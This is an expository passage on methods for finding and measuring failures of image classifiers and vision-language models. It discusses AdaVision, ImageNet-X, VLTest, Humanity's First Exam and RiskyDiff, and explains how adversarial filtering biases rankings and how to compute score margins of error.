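Gao and colleagues built AdaVision to help a person search for a model's failures using a retrieval program. The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and CLIP finds matching photographs in LAION-5B, the web collection that DASH also searches. AdaVision runs the model under test on these photographs, and the user marks some of the results as passed, failed or off-topic.

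The next search uses those judgements. AdaVision picks up to three images from the topic, preferring failures, and blends their embeddings with random weights. It then combines the blend *b* with the embedding *t* of the topic's name:

q = [sin((1 − λ)α) · b + sin(λα) · t] / sin α

Here α is the angle between *b* and *t*, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the program searches only for pictures that look like earlier failures, and at λ = 1 only for pictures that match the words. Small classifiers trained on the user's judgements put likely failures at the top of the results. When a topic is used up, the language model GPT-3 suggests new ones, for example by listing conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see.

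Forty people who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or a related field tried the tool on models that were strong at the time.

| Task | Model | What participants tested | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ViT-H/14 | bananas, brooms | 16 |
| Object detection | Google Cloud Vision | bicycles, stop signs | 16 |
| Captioning | OFA-Huge | kitchens, elementary schools | 8 |

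The rules for counting a failure were strict. In the classification task, for example, naming any object in the picture counted as correct, so a model could not fail for naming one of several objects in a photograph. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a reduced version that searched only by topic name and made no suggestions.

Participants found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the reduced version. Twelve of the 40 found two or more separate weaknesses with the full tool, compared with one person using the reduced version. Besides the countertops, they found that the classifier linked witch hats with cauldrons and that the detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. The participants judged the failures themselves while trying to find as many as possible, so it would be worth having someone else check the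 labels.

In a separate experiment, the groups found with AdaVision had failure rates two to three times those of groups found by Domino. Part of this advantage may come from having more images to search, because AdaVision can draw on five billion photographs, while Domino could only cluster an existing test set. The user study is better evidence that learning from earlier failures helps, because both versions of the tool searched the same collection.

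Gao and colleagues then trained the classifier further on the failures that participants had found. Its accuracy on unseen images from the same groups rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, and its overall accuracy on ImageNet did not fall. On five other test sets, accuracy on the classes involved rose from 78.0% to 84.0%. The weaknesses were therefore real patterns rather than accidents of a few pictures. But the training does not show what caused them, because a classifier can learn that these kitchens contain no microwave whether it had been misled by the countertop, the tiles or the toaster.

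### ImageNet-X: labelling possible causes in advance

In *ImageNet-X* (2022), Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues labelled possible causes of error before looking at any model's mistakes. Annotators compared each photograph with typical pictures of its class and marked how it differed, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, background, lighting and size. The labels cover all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and 12,000 training images.

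For each factor, a tester can calculate an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

If a model is wrong on 20% of all images and on 30% of those with an unusually small object, its error ratio for small objects is 1.5. Because the factors are the same for every model, these ratios can show whether a new design or training method has removed a weakness or only replaced it with another.

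The group compared 2,200 models and found that much the same factors were associated with their errors, whatever their design or training method. Some remedies for one weakness made another worse. For example, strong random cropping, a common way of varying the training pictures, made models less reliable on small objects.

Error ratios are correlations, so a high ratio for size may partly reflect the background, since small objects often appear in large, cluttered scenes. Wrong reference labels can also distort the ratios. A mislabeled photograph usually looks unlike typical pictures of its labeled class, so annotators may mark its shape or texture as unusual, and a good model's correct answer will be counted as an error. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, so this could noticeably raise some ratios. Recalculating them with the corrected labels would show by how much.

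### VLTest: failures that need both a new picture and a new question

A VLM can fail because of the picture, the question or the combination of the two. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) distinguishes these causes by running four versions of every test.

| Version | Picture | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | original, reconstructed | original |
| Image change only | altered | original |
| Text change only | original, reconstructed | reworded |
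| Both changes | altered | reworded |

VLTest records a joint failure only if the model answers the first three versions correctly and the fourth wrongly, and the correct answer is the same for all four. To alter a picture, it uses a network to encode the picture as a grid of codes, swaps the most frequent codes for others, and decodes the grid back into an image. Encoding and decoding can change colours or lettering even when no code is swapped, so VLTest also encodes and decodes the unaltered pictures.

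Altering a picture or rewording a question can change the correct answer. A judge model, Llama 4 Maverick, therefore first decides whether the original answer still holds, without seeing the tested model's answer. It then decides whether the tested model's answer was wrong. The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In another 14.8%, the correct answer had changed, so treating every changed output as a failure would have counted many correct responses as errors.

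Nine graduate students, none of them on the research team, checked a sample. Two people labelled each item without seeing the judge's verdict, and a third settled disagreements. They agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of the failures the judge had confirmed, depending on the kind of failure.

The tool found between 91 and 197 joint failures per 1,000 joint tests on six task-specific models, and between 112 and 250 on general VLMs, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tester who changed only pictures or only questions would have missed all of these failures.

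A joint failure doesn't necessarily mean that the model combines pictures and text badly. Each change may weaken the correct answer a little until the two together tip the balance. To check this, Duan and colleagues use the margin, which is the log-probability of the best correct answer minus that of the wrong answer the model eventually gives. If the two effects simply add up, then

predicted joint margin = image-only margin + text-only margin − starting margin

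Suppose the starting margin is 4, the image change lowers it to 1, and the text change lowers it to 2. If the effects simply add, the predicted margin with both changes is 1 + 2 − 4 = −1, which is enough to explain the failure. If each change had lowered the margin only to 3, the predicted margin would be 2, and a failure would mean that the changes had interacted. Only 16.5% of the joint failures with available scores involved such an interaction. Most of the rest came from two ordinary weaknesses adding up, and a developer could reduce these failures by working on either weakness.

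### Humanity's First Exam: mistakes that come and go

Models also make mistakes on one attempt that they avoid on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. Pictures appear in 79 of the families, and the other 57 use only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

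The builders tried each original question four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it only if at least one model had made a mistake. The question also had to be easy to explain and require no special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. A stricter score counts a family only if the model answers all of its four questions correctly on all four attempts, 16 answers in total. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this score. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on families.

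The two scores also show that Astra's errors are concentrated in a few families. If each answer had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, Astra would get all 16 right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶), but it does so in 92.4%. This concentration makes the errors easier to diagnose than if they were scattered at random.

Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. Rojas reports that the most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). The 73% is high partly because 58% of the questions include a picture, but models still made at least about twice as many errors per picture question as per text question.

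Extra reasoning also helped much less with visual questions than with text. The questions stayed the same while the length of the model's reasoning changed, so this is some evidence that the errors come from misreading the picture rather than from working out the answer afterwards.

### How people checked the exam

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that at least three of four human raters answered every original question correctly. The raters' average accuracy was 90.8%. If that average covers the same questions, then for about 37% of them, one of the four raters was wrong, so people can easily make mistakes even on these easy questions.

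The 90.8% is not a fair benchmark for the models, because the final set leaves out questions that two or more raters missed but favours questions that models missed.

The check that Faisal describes covers the 136 original questions, and the other 408 need correct reference answers too. A single wrong reference answer would make a model that always answers correctly fail the whole family, lowering its score by 0.7 percentage points. But Astra's answers differed from the reference on only 2.2% of questions, so unless Astra made the same mistakes as the builders, at most about 12 of the 544 reference answers are wrong.

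In another visual test, *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all missed the same 461 items (16% of the total) in each of three runs. *HumanSightBench* treats such shared failures as stronger evidence of a common limitation than errors by one model or model family. That is reasonable if the reference answers are right, but models also tend to share failures on items with wrong labels, so these 461 are the first to check. The models were weakest at counting, with accuracies from 4.6% to 27.5%, which fits the counting errors in Humanity's First Exam.

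### A score on a filtered set is not an everyday error rate

Only 11% of the dragonfly photographs survived ImageNet-A's filter, so a model's score on the survivors says little about the other 89%. For the photographs as downloaded, the error rate is

overall error = s × error on kept images + (1 − s) × error on discarded images

where *s* is the share that the filter keeps. Suppose two new models are both wrong on 40% of the surviving dragonflies. The first is wrong on 1% of the discarded photographs and the second on 8%. Their overall error rates are 5.3% and 11.5%, although the filtered set ranks them as equal.

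Even this calculation describes only photographs uploaded to iNaturalist, whose users tend to photograph animals on purpose and close up. It also leaves out the later selection by hand. To estimate how often a model fails in use, the tester needs a random sample of the images the system receives, with checked labels.

The same sample shows how much a diagnosed weakness matters. If a classifier fails on 30% of photographs of countertops without a microwave, and 1% of the images it receives are like this, it misclassifies 0.3% of all images because of this weakness. Fixing it would hardly change the overall error rate of a general photo service, but could be well worth the effort for a kitchen robot.

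### Filtering against one model is unfair in a ranking

Adversarial filtering can also make equally accurate models look very different. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 1,000 of 10,000 images, and a test builder keeps the 1,000 images that the first one missed.

| Classifier | Accuracy on all images | Errors shared with the filter model | Accuracy on the kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
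| Filter model | 90% | 1,000 | 0% |
| Close relative | 90% | 600 | 40% |
| Unrelated model | 90% | 250 | 75% |

The relative scores lower than the unrelated model only because it shares more of the filter model's mistakes.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how large this effect can be. Their method, RiskyDiff, uses a diffusion model to generate images that a chosen classifier gets wrong. At each step, it steers the image towards a higher value of

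loss on the intended class + λ × similarity to the class name

The first term makes the classifier fail, and the second, measured with CLIP, is meant to keep a cat looking like a cat. For each of four classifiers, 20,000 images of ImageNet classes were generated to fool it. Each classifier was wrong on between 68% and 72% of the images made against it, so all four were about equally easy to fool. But on the images made against ResNet-50, the other three were wrong only 39% to 43% of the time. A ranking based on those images would put ResNet-50 last by almost 30 points. Some of the images probably no longer show the intended class, but that would make all four classifiers look worse, so it does not explain the gap.

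A test builder can reduce this bias by filtering with several unrelated models and leaving those models out of the ranking. Models related to the filtering models can still bias the results. The five models used to choose questions for Humanity's First Exam included two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and two newer OpenAI models had the highest single-attempt scores. If new models share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, using only one OpenAI model as a filter may have helped OpenAI a little. Testers could check this by scoring the models separately on the questions that each company's older models missed.

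### How precise is the score?

Test scores also vary by chance, because another sample of images would have given a slightly different result. If a model is right on a share *p* of *n* independent images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

DASH-B has 1,341 images that don't contain the object the model is asked about. A model that answers 76.7% of them correctly has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.767 × 0.233 / 1,341), or about 2.3 percentage points, so its true accuracy on images of this kind is probably between 74.4% and 79.0%.

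This assumes that results on different images are independent. DASH-B covers 70 objects, with about 19 such images each, and a model that wrongly reports a surfboard on one empty beach will probably do so on the next. The usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of images per group and ρ measures how strongly results within a group agree. The values of ρ below are only illustrations.

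| Agreement within groups (ρ) | Equivalent number of independent images | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,341 | 2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 476 | 3.8 points |
| 0.3 | 208 | 5.7 points |
| 1 | 70 | 9.9 points |

In the last row, a model is either right on all the images of an object or wrong on all of them, so the score's precision depends only on the number of objects. Adding photographs of the same beaches would not make the score more precise.

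Testers can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole groups. They draw groups at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original set, then calculate the score. They repeat the process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting scores gives the interval. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues resampled the 136 families 10,000 times. Duan and colleagues did the same with the 100 source images behind each set of VLTest results, since the thousands of altered copies all come from those images.

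With 136 families, the simple formula gives Astra's 92.4% a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so a lead of two or three points over another model would, on its own, be weak evidence that Astra is better.

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than you would expect from their separate margins, because images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If only one of the two models is right on 10% of 1,341 independent images, the margin for the difference between their scores is about 1.96 × √(0.10 / 1,341), or 1.7 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of images would give about 3.2 points and could make a real difference look like chance.
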